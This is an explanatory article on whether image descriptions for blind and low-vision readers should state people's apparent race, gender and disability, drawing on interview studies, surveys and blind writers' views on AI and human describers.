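# Describing race, gender and disability of people in images for blind users

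## How blind people learn who is in a picture, and what is disputed

An image description is a written or spoken account of a picture for someone who cannot see it, or cannot see it comfortably. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people rely on descriptions for family photographs, news, shopping and the profile pictures of strangers. Much of what descriptions include is uncontroversial, such as the word "dog" for a picture of a dog, but describing people is harder. A sighted viewer who glances at a portrait usually forms an impression of the person's race and gender, and sometimes of a disability. Blind people, the people in the photographs, accessibility researchers and technology companies disagree about whether a description should include that impression, in what words, and on whose authority.

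### How a picture reaches the listener

A screen reader is software that reads the text on a screen aloud or sends it to a Braille display. In *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), by the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, 55% of respondents named JAWS as their main screen reader on a computer, and 92% used a screen reader on a phone or tablet. *How Blind People Interact with Visual Content on Social Networking Services*, by Voykinska, Azenkot and colleagues, points out that a sighted person can scan a page and click anywhere, whereas a screen reader user listens to its elements one at a time in a fixed order and cannot easily skip the irrelevant ones. Every word of an image description therefore takes time to hear. The order of the details also matters, because a listener hears about a face, a suit and a room in sequence, while a viewer takes them in more or less together.

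A photograph contains no text for a screen reader to read, so the web author has to supply some. Alt text (short for "alternative text") is a description in the page's code that the screen reader reads in place of the image. An older guide for web authors, *Text Alternatives for Images (alt-text)*, gives the example of a clickable Google logo, which the listener hears as "link graphic Google". If the author leaves the alt text out, the listener will probably hear the image's file name, according to web.dev's *Text Alternatives for Images*. If the author deliberately enters an empty alt text, the screen reader skips the image. This suits a decorative border, but with a portrait it gives the listener no sign that a person is pictured.

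The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose" (*Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*). Under this rule, web authors decide what the purpose of a portrait is. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) observe in *It's Complicated* that best practices for web authors give no guidance on when and how to describe people's appearance respectfully.

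Human authors, the oldest source of descriptions, also leave many images with no usable text. WebAIM (2025) checked the home pages of a million popular websites and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt text. Nearly a third had nothing useful if file names, repetitions and fillers such as "image" are counted as missing text. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, a summary of the next edition by the design agency Nexer Digital, puts the share at more than one in four. Descriptions have been far rarer on social media. Bennett and colleagues cite a finding that only 0.1% of images on Twitter had one in 2019. Voykinska and colleagues surveyed 60 blind users in early 2015 and interviewed 11. They found that blind users guessed at a photo from the text and comments around it, asked a trusted friend, or avoided the photo feature.

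Automatic tagging was a second source of descriptions. Software recognises objects in a picture and lists their names, as in the automatic alt text that Facebook launched in 2016. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, a free app for blind and low-vision people, also describes photos, and by the time of Bennett and colleagues' work its descriptions sometimes included an estimate of a person's age and gender.

The third source is the vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Be My Eyes, which has connected blind people with sighted volunteers since 2015, announced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 (*Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)*, 2023) and began rolling it out to hundreds of thousands of users that September (*Announcing 'Be My AI'*, 2023). The user takes a picture, or sends one already on the phone through the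 "share" menu, as described by the American Foundation for the Blind. The app returns a default description, meaning the text it produces before the user asks anything specific. The user can then ask follow-up questions, according to the app's listing in Microsoft's store. This is the main difference from alt text, which gives the listener one fixed sentence.

The software vendor Watermark Insights quotes a comparison by Andrew Leland, a writer with low vision, who ran the same photograph through the iPhone's built-in recognition and through GPT. The iPhone described adults in front of a building. GPT described three adult men in T-shirts in front of the Disney castle in Anaheim. The added detail is an obvious gain, but it included gender, which Leland does not report asking about.

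Blind people now routinely use AI to describe images. *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of American adults in which 79% of blind and low-vision (BLV) participants used AI for visual description. Of those users, 78% had it describe photos and 51% used it at least once a day. In WebAIM's survey, which did not control who answered, 60% of respondents commonly used AI to generate image descriptions. Hanuschock and Silverman also found that 21% of BLV users said a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. They suggest that the gap may arise because blind users cannot check the output by eye. The mistakes they recount concern a tax form and a medicine label, not people. But blind users have no better way to check a guess about a stranger's gender, and an error there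 is less likely to be obvious than an instruction to chew tablets when the medicine is a tube of ointment.

### Three parties

*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021), a study of Facebook's policies, distinguishes the interests of the person in the image, the blind user who receives the description and the person who uploaded the picture. If the last group is widened to include anyone who produces the description, the three parties to the dispute are the photographed person, the blind reader and the describer.

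Blind readers want accurate information about what other people know from the picture. The person photographed may care a great deal about which word a stranger chooses for them, or may prefer that nobody choose one. For example, a transgender man who has told only his friends that he is transgender has reason to worry about a public caption even if it is accurate. The describer may be a friend with a few seconds to spare, a museum with a style guide, or a company that uses a model to describe millions of pictures and must answer to customers, critics and courts for the descriptions.

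The three parties do not have equal power. Bennett and colleagues note that describers often decide whether someone's appearance deserves a mention, and often do not use screen readers themselves. They cite the film *Black Panther*, for which a white British narrator recorded the audio description (the spoken account of the action for blind audiences). Critics objected that he would apparently be choosing what to mention and leave out in a film its makers meant to be unapologetically Black. One person can have more than one of the three roles, though. The 25 screen reader users whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed all belonged to racial or gender minorities, and most of them posted and described their own photographs as well as listening to descriptions of other people's.

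### Identity, appearance and misrepresentation

Identity language assigns a person to a social category, such as "Black", "woman" or "disabled". Appearance language describes only what is visible, such as skin tone, hairstyle, clothing or a white cane. Bennett and colleagues make the same distinction and count make-up, accessories and access technologies (canes, guide dogs, wheelchairs) as appearance. The distinction is useful, but appearance language can still imply an identity. For example, "white cane" names an object, but nearly everyone who hears it will think "blind".

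Misrepresentation means describing a person as having a race, gender or disability that is not theirs, or erasing one that is. Examples include a caption that calls a non-binary person a woman and a description that leaves readers believing a disabled person is not disabled.

Race, gender and disability are social categories, so a person's appearance reveals them only in part. Bennett and colleagues define race as a way of sorting people by ancestry, culture, physical features, behaviour and self-identification, among other things. A photograph records the physical features and perhaps a little of the culture, such as dress. Gender involves a person's body, their inner sense of themselves and how they present themselves to others. A photograph shows some of the body and how the person presented themselves at that moment, but not their inner sense of themselves. Disability depends on norms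 about how bodies and minds should work and on whether the person identifies as disabled, and many disabilities are not visible in a photograph.

Blind people also form ideas of other people's race, gender and disability. Bennett and colleagues draw on earlier research in which blind people did this from visual and non-visual cues, and on interviews in which blind people were very unsure of their own methods for judging race and gender. Blind people can be prejudiced too. At the 2020 convention of the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, Black blind activists described numerous racist encounters with other blind people. An Indian woman told Bennett and colleagues that blind acquaintances keep taking her for white because of the way she talks. If a describer leaves out a trait, the listener may therefore guess it anyway, and a guess based on an accent can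 be worse than one based on a photograph.

### One photograph, five descriptions

Suppose a conference publishes a photograph of its opening session. The speaker stands at a lectern, talking into a microphone and holding a white cane. They have dark brown skin and close-cropped grey hair, and wear a navy suit and small gold earrings. The describer knows nothing more about them. The speaker identifies as Black, non-binary and low-vision, with enough sight to read large print.

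| Way of describing | Wording |
|---|---|
| Identity language | "A blind Black woman speaks at a lectern, holding a white cane." |
| Appearance language | "A person with dark brown skin, close-cropped grey hair and a navy suit speaks at a lectern, holding a white cane." |
| Hedge | "A person who appears to be a Black woman, possibly blind, speaks at a lectern, holding a white cane." |
| Omission | "A person in a navy suit speaks at a lectern." |
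| Refusal | "A person in a navy suit speaks at a lectern. I can't tell you this person's race or gender, or whether they have a disability." |

Identity language conveys in a few words roughly what many sighted viewers would conclude. A blind Black student who wonders whether anyone like her attends this conference has her answer. But the describer has made three claims in the same tone, though "Black" is right, "woman" is wrong, and "blind" claims more than a white cane shows, since people with some sight use them too. The student cannot tell which claims are accurate, and may well call the speaker "ma'am" if she goes up to them afterwards.

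Describing only a person's appearance avoids saying anything false, but it takes more words and leaves listeners to infer the speaker's race. Most will do so at once, and some will get it wrong. Someone who has never seen colour knows what "dark brown skin" means only from what other people have said about it.

Hedging means stating a trait with a marker of doubt, such as "appears to be." It is more honest than a bare label because the describer warns the listener that the trait is a guess. But if the same hedge is applied to a speaker's race, which is right, and gender, which is wrong, the listener can't tell which to doubt. The speaker is also still recorded as a woman.

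Omitting a trait means leaving it out without saying so. The short version contains no errors, and it is the best of the five for a listener who only wants to know whether the session has begun. But it gives her no sign that anything is missing, so she has little reason to ask a follow-up question, even if the app would answer it. Several of Bennett and colleagues' interviewees believed that people assume someone is white, cisgender (of the gender assigned at birth) and non-disabled unless told otherwise. If they are right, the short version misrepresents this speaker on all three counts. It also leaves out the cane, which everyone in the hall could see.

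Refusing means openly declining to give the trait. The listener learns no more about the speaker than she would if the trait were omitted, but she knows what is missing and can ask a friend or try another tool. She also knows that the sighted people in the room have information she has been denied. Refusals occur mostly in conversations with a VLM; few people would write one into alt text.

A trait's salience, or how much it matters to the meaning of an image for a particular reader, depends heavily on where the image appears. On a page about a panel on race and disability in medicine, the speaker's identity is close to being the point of the photograph, and W3C's "equivalent purpose" seems to require some description of it. On a page about the hall's new sound system, it hardly matters, except perhaps to the student, whose reasons the alt text writer cannot know. Bennett and colleagues show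 how much the right wording can vary, using a real photograph of a masked person walking down a street with a cane. When the describer knows the person's preferred labels, the description opens with "a Black, disabled, non-binary person"; when the describer does not, it can use "a person with darker skin" instead. For an audience of friends, a first name may be enough.

There are four views on what the describer of the conference photograph should write. Some people think a blind reader should get whatever a sighted viewer would take from the picture, including the speaker's apparent race, gender and disability. Others think the describer should report the speaker's skin, hair, clothes and cane, and leave any conclusion about identity to the reader. A more cautious group would leave out race, gender and disability, because they think a picture is poor evidence of these traits and a wrong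 label can do more harm than a missing one. A fourth group thinks the speaker should decide, and that the describer should use the speaker's own words and respect a wish not to be labelled.

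## What blind people say they want to know about the people in a picture

Each of these four views has supporters among blind people, many of whom hold parts of more than one. Much of the evidence comes from three interview studies from 2020 and 2021, each with fewer than 30 participants. Small interview studies are a good way to learn why people want something but a poor way to measure how many do.

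### Whom the researchers asked

Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision adults, aged 18 to 67, for *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* The title comes from a participant's complaint about Facebook, where a description might list only a person, shoes and trees. The researchers recruited participants through social media, a mailing list for people with visual impairments, and word of mouth at a training centre. They met 25 participants in person, all within 50 miles of one American metropolitan area, and telephoned the other three. In interviews of up to two hours, each participant opened several kinds of site or document on their own phone and explained what they would want to know about the pictures there.

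Stangl and colleagues recorded the range of wishes and chose not to count how many people held each one. They also collected ratings on a numerical scale but left them out of the results because participants gave the same score for different reasons. A 3 could mean that someone did not care or that they found the question ethically complicated. The study therefore shows that some blind people want to know a stranger's race, but not how many do.

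Bennett and colleagues instead recruited through their first author, who is blind. She approached people she knew in the blind community, especially leaders of activist groups for blind people of colour and blind LGBTQ+ people, partly to build trust with participants who had told only some people about their gender. The 25 adults used a screen reader for most of their computing and browsed social media several times a week. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour (BIPOC) and 11 were not cisgender; three belonged to both groups. Fourteen were totally blind, though 17 of the 25 had visual memories of people's features. All but one were between 20 and 42. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered the participants' own identities, the photographs they post, what they want to learn about other people, the wording they prefer and, at the end, AI.

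Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that people recruited this way were more open to talking about race, gender and disability than a random sample would have been, and possibly knew more about bias in AI. Image descriptions were particularly important to nine of the participants, many of whom campaigned for descriptions on social media or worked in accessibility. No white cisgender people took part, so the study has no comparison group. If 19 of the 25 participants say they want something, we can't infer that the same proportion of blind people in general want it.

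Strangers had mistaken the race or gender of most of these participants, who could therefore speak both as readers of descriptions and as people whom descriptions are likely to mislabel. Few people in a general sample of blind people could do both. Stangl and colleagues list their participants' gender, age, education and diagnosis but not their race, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether blind people of colour want anything different from white blind people.

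### How wishes change with the setting

Stangl and colleagues trace the idea that one description cannot suit every setting to interviews in 2005 with five blind people, who thought that the most useful information depended on the context. Stangl and colleagues studied seven settings one at a time, and the answers about people differed a good deal from one setting to another.

| Where the picture appears | What participants wanted to know about the people in it |
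|---|---|
| News articles | Who they are, what they are doing, their expressions, whether they are famous; in some cases their race or ethnicity |
| Social networks | Who and how many they are, facial expression, body language, what they are doing, any remarkable clothing |
| Online shops | The model's body shape and how the garment fits |
| Employers' websites | Facial expressions, clothing, the work they are doing; for some participants, how diverse the staff are |
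| Dating sites | Hair colour and style, body type or weight, clothing, tattoos; for some, eye colour and race or skin tone |
| Office documents and e-books | Whatever the purpose of the image calls for |

Stangl and colleagues listed a detail as wanted in a setting if at least one participant thought it important. By this low standard, participants wanted to know about gender in five of the seven settings, race or diversity also in five, and eye colour and tattoos in only one. Their answers about dating sites were guesses, because none of them had ever used one. The list has no separate entry for disability, so the study provides little evidence about when blind readers want to know that someone is disabled.

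The reasons people give are more informative than the list of what they want. One woman wanted news descriptions to mention race because it would help hold the news accountable for racial profiling. A 64-year-old access consultant wanted to know whether the people in a company's board photographs were "a bunch of white guys", but he did not want a third party telling him that somebody was handsome or beautiful. The describer has to judge both race and looks, but he evidently thought that a stranger's judgement of race would tell him something about the company, unlike a stranger's taste in looks.

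Participants disagreed about when a description should mention race. Some thought it was necessary when the picture accompanied a story about social justice or a matter of cultural interest. Others wanted all the information a sighted person has, which would mean mentioning race wherever it is visible. A third group doubted that anyone could determine race from a picture alone, and thought that perhaps only the person shown could say whether a description was accurate. A better understanding of each website would not resolve these disagreements, because they are also about fairness and evidence.

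In a second study, *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions to Satisfy the Information Wants of People*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) distinguish where a picture appears (its source) from the reader's purpose in looking at it (the information goal), and call a pairing of the two a "scenario". They also interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people. According to an unsigned online summary of the study, each participant considered the same five images in five scenarios: learning about working conditions from a news site, buying a gift, finding out what a friend was up to on social media, planning a trip and sharing a photograph of their own. That makes 25 combinations per person and 700 responses in all.

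This design is useful because it keeps the picture the same. In the 2020 interviews, the news and shop photographs were different pictures, so some of the difference in what people wanted to know could have come from what the pictures showed. Here only the scenario changed, and participants still wanted different details. For the news site, they asked what people were doing and what the workplace was like. For the shop, they asked about the clothes and furniture. For social media, they wanted to know the poster's intent and how the people were related.

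According to the summary of Stangl and colleagues' paper, the details participants wanted in all five scenarios included a person's name or identity, clothing style and gender. These belong to what the paper calls a "minimum viable description", the content worth including whatever the reader is doing. Participants wanted to know about race or diversity, and about profession, in only some scenarios, and about height, posture and hair colour in just one. The summary is not quite consistent about race, since it later describes race and ethnicity as information participants consistently wanted. The 700 responses come from only 28 people, so they are better evidence of how one person's wishes shift between scenarios than of how wishes differ across the blind population. In an article by CU Boulder (2021), Stangl called the research "a proof of concept".

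Based on these results, almost any description of the conference photograph would include the speaker's apparent gender. It would include skin colour or race on the page about the panel on race and disability, but probably not on the page about the sound system. This guidance helps only a describer who knows the scenario. An app that receives a photograph through a phone's "share" menu may have no information about the source or the reader's goal unless the user provides it.

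One partial remedy is to let software read the text around a picture. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) mentions earlier systems that do this, for instance by replacing "woman" with "Mira". The name is enough for a friend of Mira's, but a reader who has never heard of her loses the description. For this reason, Bennett and colleagues recommend giving both the name and the appearance of famous people. Blind readers want to know who gets represented in the media, and they can't learn this from a name unless they already know what the person looks like.

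*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), on how visually impaired people use AI models that accept images, lists gender among the things people want to know on every platform and hair colour as something they want to know specifically on dating sites. It takes both points from the 2020 interviews, so it is not independent evidence for them. It also extends the point about context to video, citing research which recommends that descriptions of entertainment focus on the people and descriptions of how-to videos on actions and tools. Van Hyning and Chundury (2026), in *‘Metadata is wonderful, but there’s a coldness to it’*, used a different method, bringing blind and sighted people together at the Library of Congress to work out which categories of information they value in descriptions of heritage images.

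### Four situations in which appearance matters

The contexts in which blind people want to know what others look like can be divided by website or by situation. Bennett and colleagues asked participants when they seek out this information, on social media or in person, and grouped the answers into four situations, all involving people whose appearance the participant does not already know. The counts show how many participants stressed each situation in conversation, but others might also have agreed with it if asked.

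Nineteen participants wanted appearance information when a conversation is about identity, whether openly, as in a discussion of racism, or implicitly, as in a discussion of police encounters or housing. One participant, Blue, a Black DeafBlind man, disagreed online with a Black activist he followed. She told him he was being typical of a man talking to someone who presents as a woman. Blue had not known she was a woman and had not assigned her a gender. Because of experiences like his, several participants read such discussions without joining in.

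About half the participants wanted to "read a room", meaning to judge who is present, how to speak to them and whether anyone there is like themselves. Kai once joined a large training group whose members introduced themselves by posting photographs. Some members saw hers and invited her to a group for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. This saved her the work of finding them, but she regretted that she couldn't pick them out from their photographs herself. She and other participants found it disappointing to depend on people reaching out, but more reliable than guessing.

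Representation in the media also mattered to about half of the participants. Bennett and colleagues give 13 for media and 12 for reading a room in their numbered list but swap the two figures in the running text, so the exact counts are uncertain. Some of this interest is practical. Sasqya has wavy, frizzy hair and looks for products made for it. If a product's model doesn't have similar hair, she trusts the product less, even when the label has all the right claims on it. Shop descriptions seldom mention what the model looks like, and participants in her position ended up asking sighted people for more help than they wanted.

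Ten participants wanted the information when looking for a particular perspective, such as a book or business whose author or owner had a certain background. Bassam heard that an Asian-owned business he used had changed hands. He did not want to ask the new owner about his background outright, so he remarked that the previous owners had been a Korean family, and the owner replied that he was Korean too. Bennett and colleagues give this as an example of how much effort it takes to find out indirectly what others hope to learn by glancing at a photograph.

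A photograph probably would not have told Bassam that the owner was Korean rather than Chinese or Japanese. In several of these situations, participants want to know about a person's identity and experience, and appearance is only a clue. Emmett, for example, gives more weight in discussions to people who have lived as non-white, transgender or disabled. Yet when asked how a stranger should describe *them*, 24 of the 25 participants preferred concrete details such as skin tone to a label. A description written that way would give Emmett some of what he needs, and he would have to infer the rest.

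The findings of the two sets of interviews overlap considerably here. The access consultant who asked about a company's board and the woman who worried about racial profiling in the news both cared about representation, and neither came from an activist network. People also want such information in person. Hanley and colleagues cite research in which blind people in public spaces wanted to recognise acquaintances and to learn the physical attributes and demographics of the people around them.

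### Guessing, and being guessed wrong

Without descriptions, Bennett and colleagues' participants guessed from voices that sounded to them like those of a particular race or gender, and from telltale words, such as "we" in a remark about the trans community. During the interviews, some realized they were relying on the same kinds of stereotypes that had caused trouble in their own lives.

Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that someone had misrepresented them, and 13 of these believed it had significantly harmed them, either in the past or at the time of the interview. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants reported this harm, compared with four of the 17 BIPOC participants. The other six of the 19, two non-binary or transgender and four BIPOC, said misrepresentation had not affected them much.

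These figures slightly overstate the contrast. They add up to 19 only if each person is counted once, and they account for all 11 non-binary and transgender participants, so the three people who belonged to both groups must be among the 11. That leaves 14 cisgender BIPOC participants, four of whom reported significant harm. Four in 14 is still far below nine in 11, but with groups this small, a few different recruits could have changed either figure considerably.

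Aqua, who is Latinx and uses "they", has spent a lot of time teaching people to write image descriptions, and people have then misgendered them in those descriptions, which Aqua called "pretty painful". Participants' stories about race were more often about people, including other blind people, repeatedly guessing wrong. One participant took a new name rooted in their own culture, hoping that people on the telephone would stop assuming they were white. Few participants told stories about disability, even though the question covered misrepresentation of any kind. Bennett and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because other research has found that misrepresentation of disability is rampant.

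It is hard to write a single rule for describers because gender is among the few things that readers in the 2021 study wanted to know in every scenario, but it is also the trait that participants in these interviews were most often hurt to see misstated. Readers wanted to know race in fewer scenarios, and fewer interview participants reported significant harm from mistakes about it.

### Asking for more than they give

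Participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than they disclosed about their own. Eleven often wondered what people looked like and thought that the information should be available on request, but ten of them generally felt embarrassed to ask. Twenty-two participants posted photographs at least once a month, and 21 of these wrote or obtained descriptions for them. Twenty regularly described what they were doing, the same number regularly described what they were wearing, and 16 described the background. Only three regularly mentioned their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew, though not every time. Aqua, for instance, adds a reminder every few photographs.

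Familiarity explains most of this apparent double standard. All 22 participants assumed that their viewers were mostly people they already knew, and one of them, Kimsan, pointed out that her friends mostly know what she looks like. The participants' own questions were about strangers. Bennett and colleagues asked the 19 who left these traits out whether anything would change their minds. Eleven thought they might describe their appearance in a public post, and 16 thought they might if they were speaking about their race, gender or disabilities. People do not always act as they predict, but these answers suggest that the participants would apply much the same standard to themselves as to others.

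This reticence applies only partly to disability. Seventeen of the 21 who described their photographs regularly mentioned access technologies such as white canes, which implies a disability without stating it.

Some of the reluctance has another source. Yvonne worried that if descriptions of appearance became expected, people from minorities would be pressured to reveal more about themselves than they wanted to. She thought this unfair, since such information matters so much in certain discussions only because of prejudices they are not to blame for. She saw the blind reader's need as real, but thought that meeting it burdens the person photographed. Of the 25 participants, 24 wanted people to have control over how AI describes them.

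Sophie, the Indian woman whom blind acquaintances keep taking for white, also worried about emphasis. She pointed out that a sighted person looking at a photograph does not necessarily notice race first, or at all, whereas a description that always includes it draws the listener's attention to it every time. She thought such a description would give a different impression from the photograph, even if every word were true. This objection is stronger for speech than for print because a screen reader user cannot easily skip a phrase. Others, including Marvelette, a Latina participant, feared that regularly mentioning these traits would encourage racist or transphobic attitudes among blind people, although Marvelette did not think this justified withholding the information.

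The objection is to routine mention, so it doesn't conflict with the four situations above. Someone could want race described in a discussion of policing and find it intrusive in a picture of a birthday cake. People also disagree about how much detail they want. In the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues, one participant said she would "rather be on sensory overload", while another had loved long descriptions when she was younger but no longer had time for them.

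### Whether AI should do the describing

Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study knew AI descriptions from Facebook, the iPhone's photo library and Seeing AI, and generally did not trust them. If a picture mattered, they would look for a person to describe it. Several used Seeing AI's guesses at age and gender as a party game. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, took photos of themselves out of curiosity, and the AI described them sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Creo found this both funny and frustrating.

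Most participants were at first enthusiastic about future systems that might describe race, gender and disability. Parker said "I favor something rather than nothing", even if the system got some people's identities wrong. Participants then weighed better access against the risk of misrepresentation, and they split into three groups. Six still wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them over time. Nine opposed release for now but hoped it would become acceptable later. Ten doubted that AI should describe these traits at all. The objections were mainly about the harm a biased system could do to people who already face discrimination.

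The order of the questions may have influenced this result. If a participant did not talk freely about bias, the interviewer brought up known cases, such as the finding that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men. The preferences that Bennett and colleagues report came after this. They defend the procedure by arguing that researchers who heard only the early enthusiasm could easily have taken it as support for their own faith in technology. Hearing about an AI failure may have made some participants more cautious, but 15 of the 25 had raised bias before the interviewer did, so prompting is unlikely to explain most of the opposition. Recruitment through activist networks probably explains some of it.

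The participants were also judging a kind of description that hardly existed. To Bennett and colleagues' knowledge, most automatic descriptions at the time did not mention race, gender or disability, and they suggest that later research test working prototypes with people. A 2025 survey by Hanuschock and Silverman found that VLMs have since made AI descriptions part of everyday life for many blind people. The participants who objected may not have changed their minds, though. Several participants conceded in 2021 that, because descriptions were so scarce, a tool that produced more of them might be worth having even if it did harm. Someone who thinks this way could use such a tool every day and still believe that the company should not have released it.

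## The case for telling blind users what a sighted viewer would see

The case for telling blind readers whatever a sighted viewer would learn from a picture is based on equal access. If sighted people can see something about the speaker in the conference photograph and act on it, a describer who leaves it out is deciding what blind readers may know.

### How the argument runs

Some blind people argue that image descriptions should tell them what sighted viewers can see. Tracey, whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed, reasoned that if a photo gives sighted people clues about someone, "we should be given comparable information". Hanley and colleagues quote a similar complaint about names from Matt King, an accessibility specialist at Facebook, who said that if everyone else can see that a picture shows Donald Trump, he should be able to know that too. Nobody asks sighted people to justify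 looking at a face, so on this view the person withholding the information needs a reason, rather than the blind user who wants it.

Sighted people also use what they see. Jay, another participant, learned that someone had posted a word that members of a particular group use among themselves. Jay would probably have challenged the poster, but a sighted friend could tell that the poster was a person of colour, looked up the word and decided the usage was fine. Sophie, who is Indian, heard a co-worker complain that she, "the Black woman", earned far less than a man. Sophie had not known that her co-worker was Black, and thought they might have talked about such things earlier if she had. When Yvonne talks to someone about race, she sometimes wants to know whether they are a person of colour, because it affects how much of herself she reveals.

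Lacking this information is worse when everyone else has it and assumes you do too. Some participants had confusing and unpleasant exchanges online because others assumed they could see profile pictures. Aqua moderates a Facebook group where some posts ask white members not to comment. Aqua can't see who is white, so Aqua tells commenters that they may or may not be white, but that if they are, this is not the place for them. Tracey thought that leaving the information out also encourages the belief that blind people don't need it or don't make judgements based on it.

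The argument for telling blind users what a sighted viewer would see doesn't depend on whether anyone can read race or gender accurately from a picture. Suppose most people at a conference take a non-binary speaker for a woman. Their impression is wrong, but it still affects how they address the speaker and what they say afterwards. A blind student who knows about this impression can make sense of what she hears. This is a good reason to tell her, provided the describer presents it as an impression.

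Hanley and colleagues argue that it would be paternalistic for a company to remove every visual detail that might hint at gender. The company would be imposing on blind users its own view of whether people should draw such inferences, while sighted users would still draw them.

### Evidence or conclusions

Accessibility consultant Sina Bahram and museum professional Anna Chiaretta Lavatelli wrote the image description guidelines for Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum. In the museum's *On Striving for Digital Inclusion*, they warn that people who try to be politically correct tend to withhold information without meaning to. Their general rule is that describers should share whatever they can see with people who can't. The museum calls the guidelines a living document, but this rule still has the wording that Hanley and colleagues quoted in 2021.

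Bahram, who is blind, also discussed the issue on a panel of blind technologists, TWIML's *Accessibility and Computer Vision* (2020). Hanley and colleagues report that his example was a photo of someone using a wheelchair. He was not necessarily interested in identifying a disability, and he accepted that the wheelchair might not matter in some contexts, but in others it would be critical. He objected to describers leaving it out because the subject is difficult, which he called "implicit censorship". His argument is about the describer's motives. Omitting the wheelchair because the picture is about the building is an editorial choice, but a describer who omits it out of embarrassment puts their own comfort ahead of the reader's knowledge.

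However, Bahram does not want describers to report everything a sighted viewer might conclude. He would describe skin colour but not ethnicity, because viewers can only infer ethnicity. Two of Bennett and colleagues' participants thought instead that a sighted describer who has assumed something about a person's identity should say so. To them, describing only appearance withholds information and departs from how people normally talk. All but one of the participants preferred concrete details to labels from a stranger, so at least one of these two must have seen merit in both approaches.

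Equal access can mean describing the visual cues or stating what a sighted viewer would conclude from them. Describing the cues lets readers judge for themselves, but Hanley and colleagues point out that sighted people rely on so many subtle cues that they may be unable to list them all. A description of the speaker's suit and earrings omits most of what made the describer think "woman". Stating the conclusion conveys the effect of those cues, but readers can no longer examine them.

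Parker prefers "something rather than nothing", even with mistakes, and this is attractive because human descriptions are so scarce. Cooper Hewitt's *Prioritizing Image Descriptions and Digital Equity* reports that a staff team wrote 842 descriptions in the first three weeks of a project covering more than 210,000 images. At that rate, describing all the images would take about 14 years.

But Parker's position goes beyond equal access. If a model calls someone a man when every sighted viewer would see a woman, the blind reader learns neither the person's gender nor how other people see them. Tracey, who argued for comparable information, also dreaded having to correct an AI system that assigned the wrong gender every time Tracey uploaded a photo. Tracey answered the argument that some description is better than none by saying that a picture may be meant partly to show that the person in it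 is trans.

### Blind people disagree about self-description at events

At some meetings and conferences, speakers now describe their own appearance before they begin. This is a useful test of the equal-access view because the speakers choose the words, so if blind listeners still object, it can't be because a stranger has mislabelled someone.

Guidance for organisers mostly favours self-description. *Self-description for inclusive meetings*, from the British audio description company VocalEyes, calls it part of a speaker's professional responsibilities. It uses a version of the parity argument, that sighted people take in a lot of visual information about each other without anyone having to define it or consent to it. GSA's *Visual descriptions guide*, written for a technology unit of the US government, makes self-description optional but strongly recommends it, partly because it tells listeners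 who else from their own group is present. The Washington State LGBTQ Commission (2025) also recommends self-description and lists race, gender and community identity among the social cues it provides. This advice comes from a company that sells description and from two public bodies, so it is weak evidence of what blind people want.

Blind writers disagree about this. In *Do We Need Self-Description?*, a post on the blog of the disability charity Easterseals, Beth recalls a journalist who offered to describe herself when they met at a restaurant. Beth asked why she would want that. She would "rather not know" what people look like, and considers it an advantage of blindness that she judges them by what they say and do. She also doubts that people describe themselves accurately. After an online memorial for a close friend, an organiser apologised to her because the speakers had not described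 themselves, but Beth had been much more interested in hearing their stories about her friend.

Thomas Reid, a podcaster who lost his sight as an adult, defends self-description in *Making a Case for Self-Description* (2022). He acknowledges that most of the blind people who replied to a sighted student's question about it on Reddit thought it unimportant and a waste of time. Mark Lasser had argued in the *Braille Monitor*, the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, that self-descriptions give too much weight to race, gender and age while ignoring other things sighted people notice, such as attractiveness, weight, blemishes and unusual clothes. Reid replies that identity already affects people's health care, wages and chances of owning a home, so mentioning it does not make it important.

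Reid's reply does not fully answer Lasser, who complains partly that blind listeners don't get the same information as sighted ones. A speaker who mentions her race and her blue jacket but not the stain on it gives listeners a different picture from the one the rest of the audience sees. Joel Snyder, writing as a professional audio describer, asks on what basis speakers should choose what to mention. A describer can work out what matters in a play or film, but someone introducing themselves has no comparable guide. A self-description can also tell listeners more than a glance would. The blog Sightless Scribbles, which supports the practice, gives the example of a dark-skinned person whom nobody would know to be French by looking.

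A more practical complaint is that descriptions take time. Snyder points out that if 20 people each take a minute, they can use up a considerable part of a meeting. Reid's introduction covers his skin, race, beard, dark glasses, hoodie and pronouns in 39 words. It takes him less than 15 seconds, so 20 of that length would take less than five minutes. He blames long, awkward introductions on organisers who ask for descriptions without warning, and recommends preparing them with a template. Preparation wouldn't help everyone, though. 18F's *Visual descriptions guide* mentions women who were reluctant to describe themselves because they feared colleagues would judge their looks instead of their competence.

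Another option is to describe speakers only when someone asks. Reid rejects this because it forces blind attendees to identify themselves, which some avoid for fear of stigma or of losing their livelihood. This is a strong argument about meetings, but it applies less to photographs, because people can question an AI app in private without identifying themselves to others. Both writers can also get what they want from a photograph, since Reid can ask for the details and Beth can ignore them, while at a live event they both have to listen to the same introduction. The dispute is therefore a reason not to make everyone hear about appearance, but it does not justify withholding the information from people who want it.

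### A glance and a sentence

Sophie's worry about emphasis remains, because a sighted viewer can notice someone's race and forget it a moment later, but every listener has to hear the sentence that mentions it. Reid's point that race already matters in society doesn't settle whether a caption for a birthday party should mention it.

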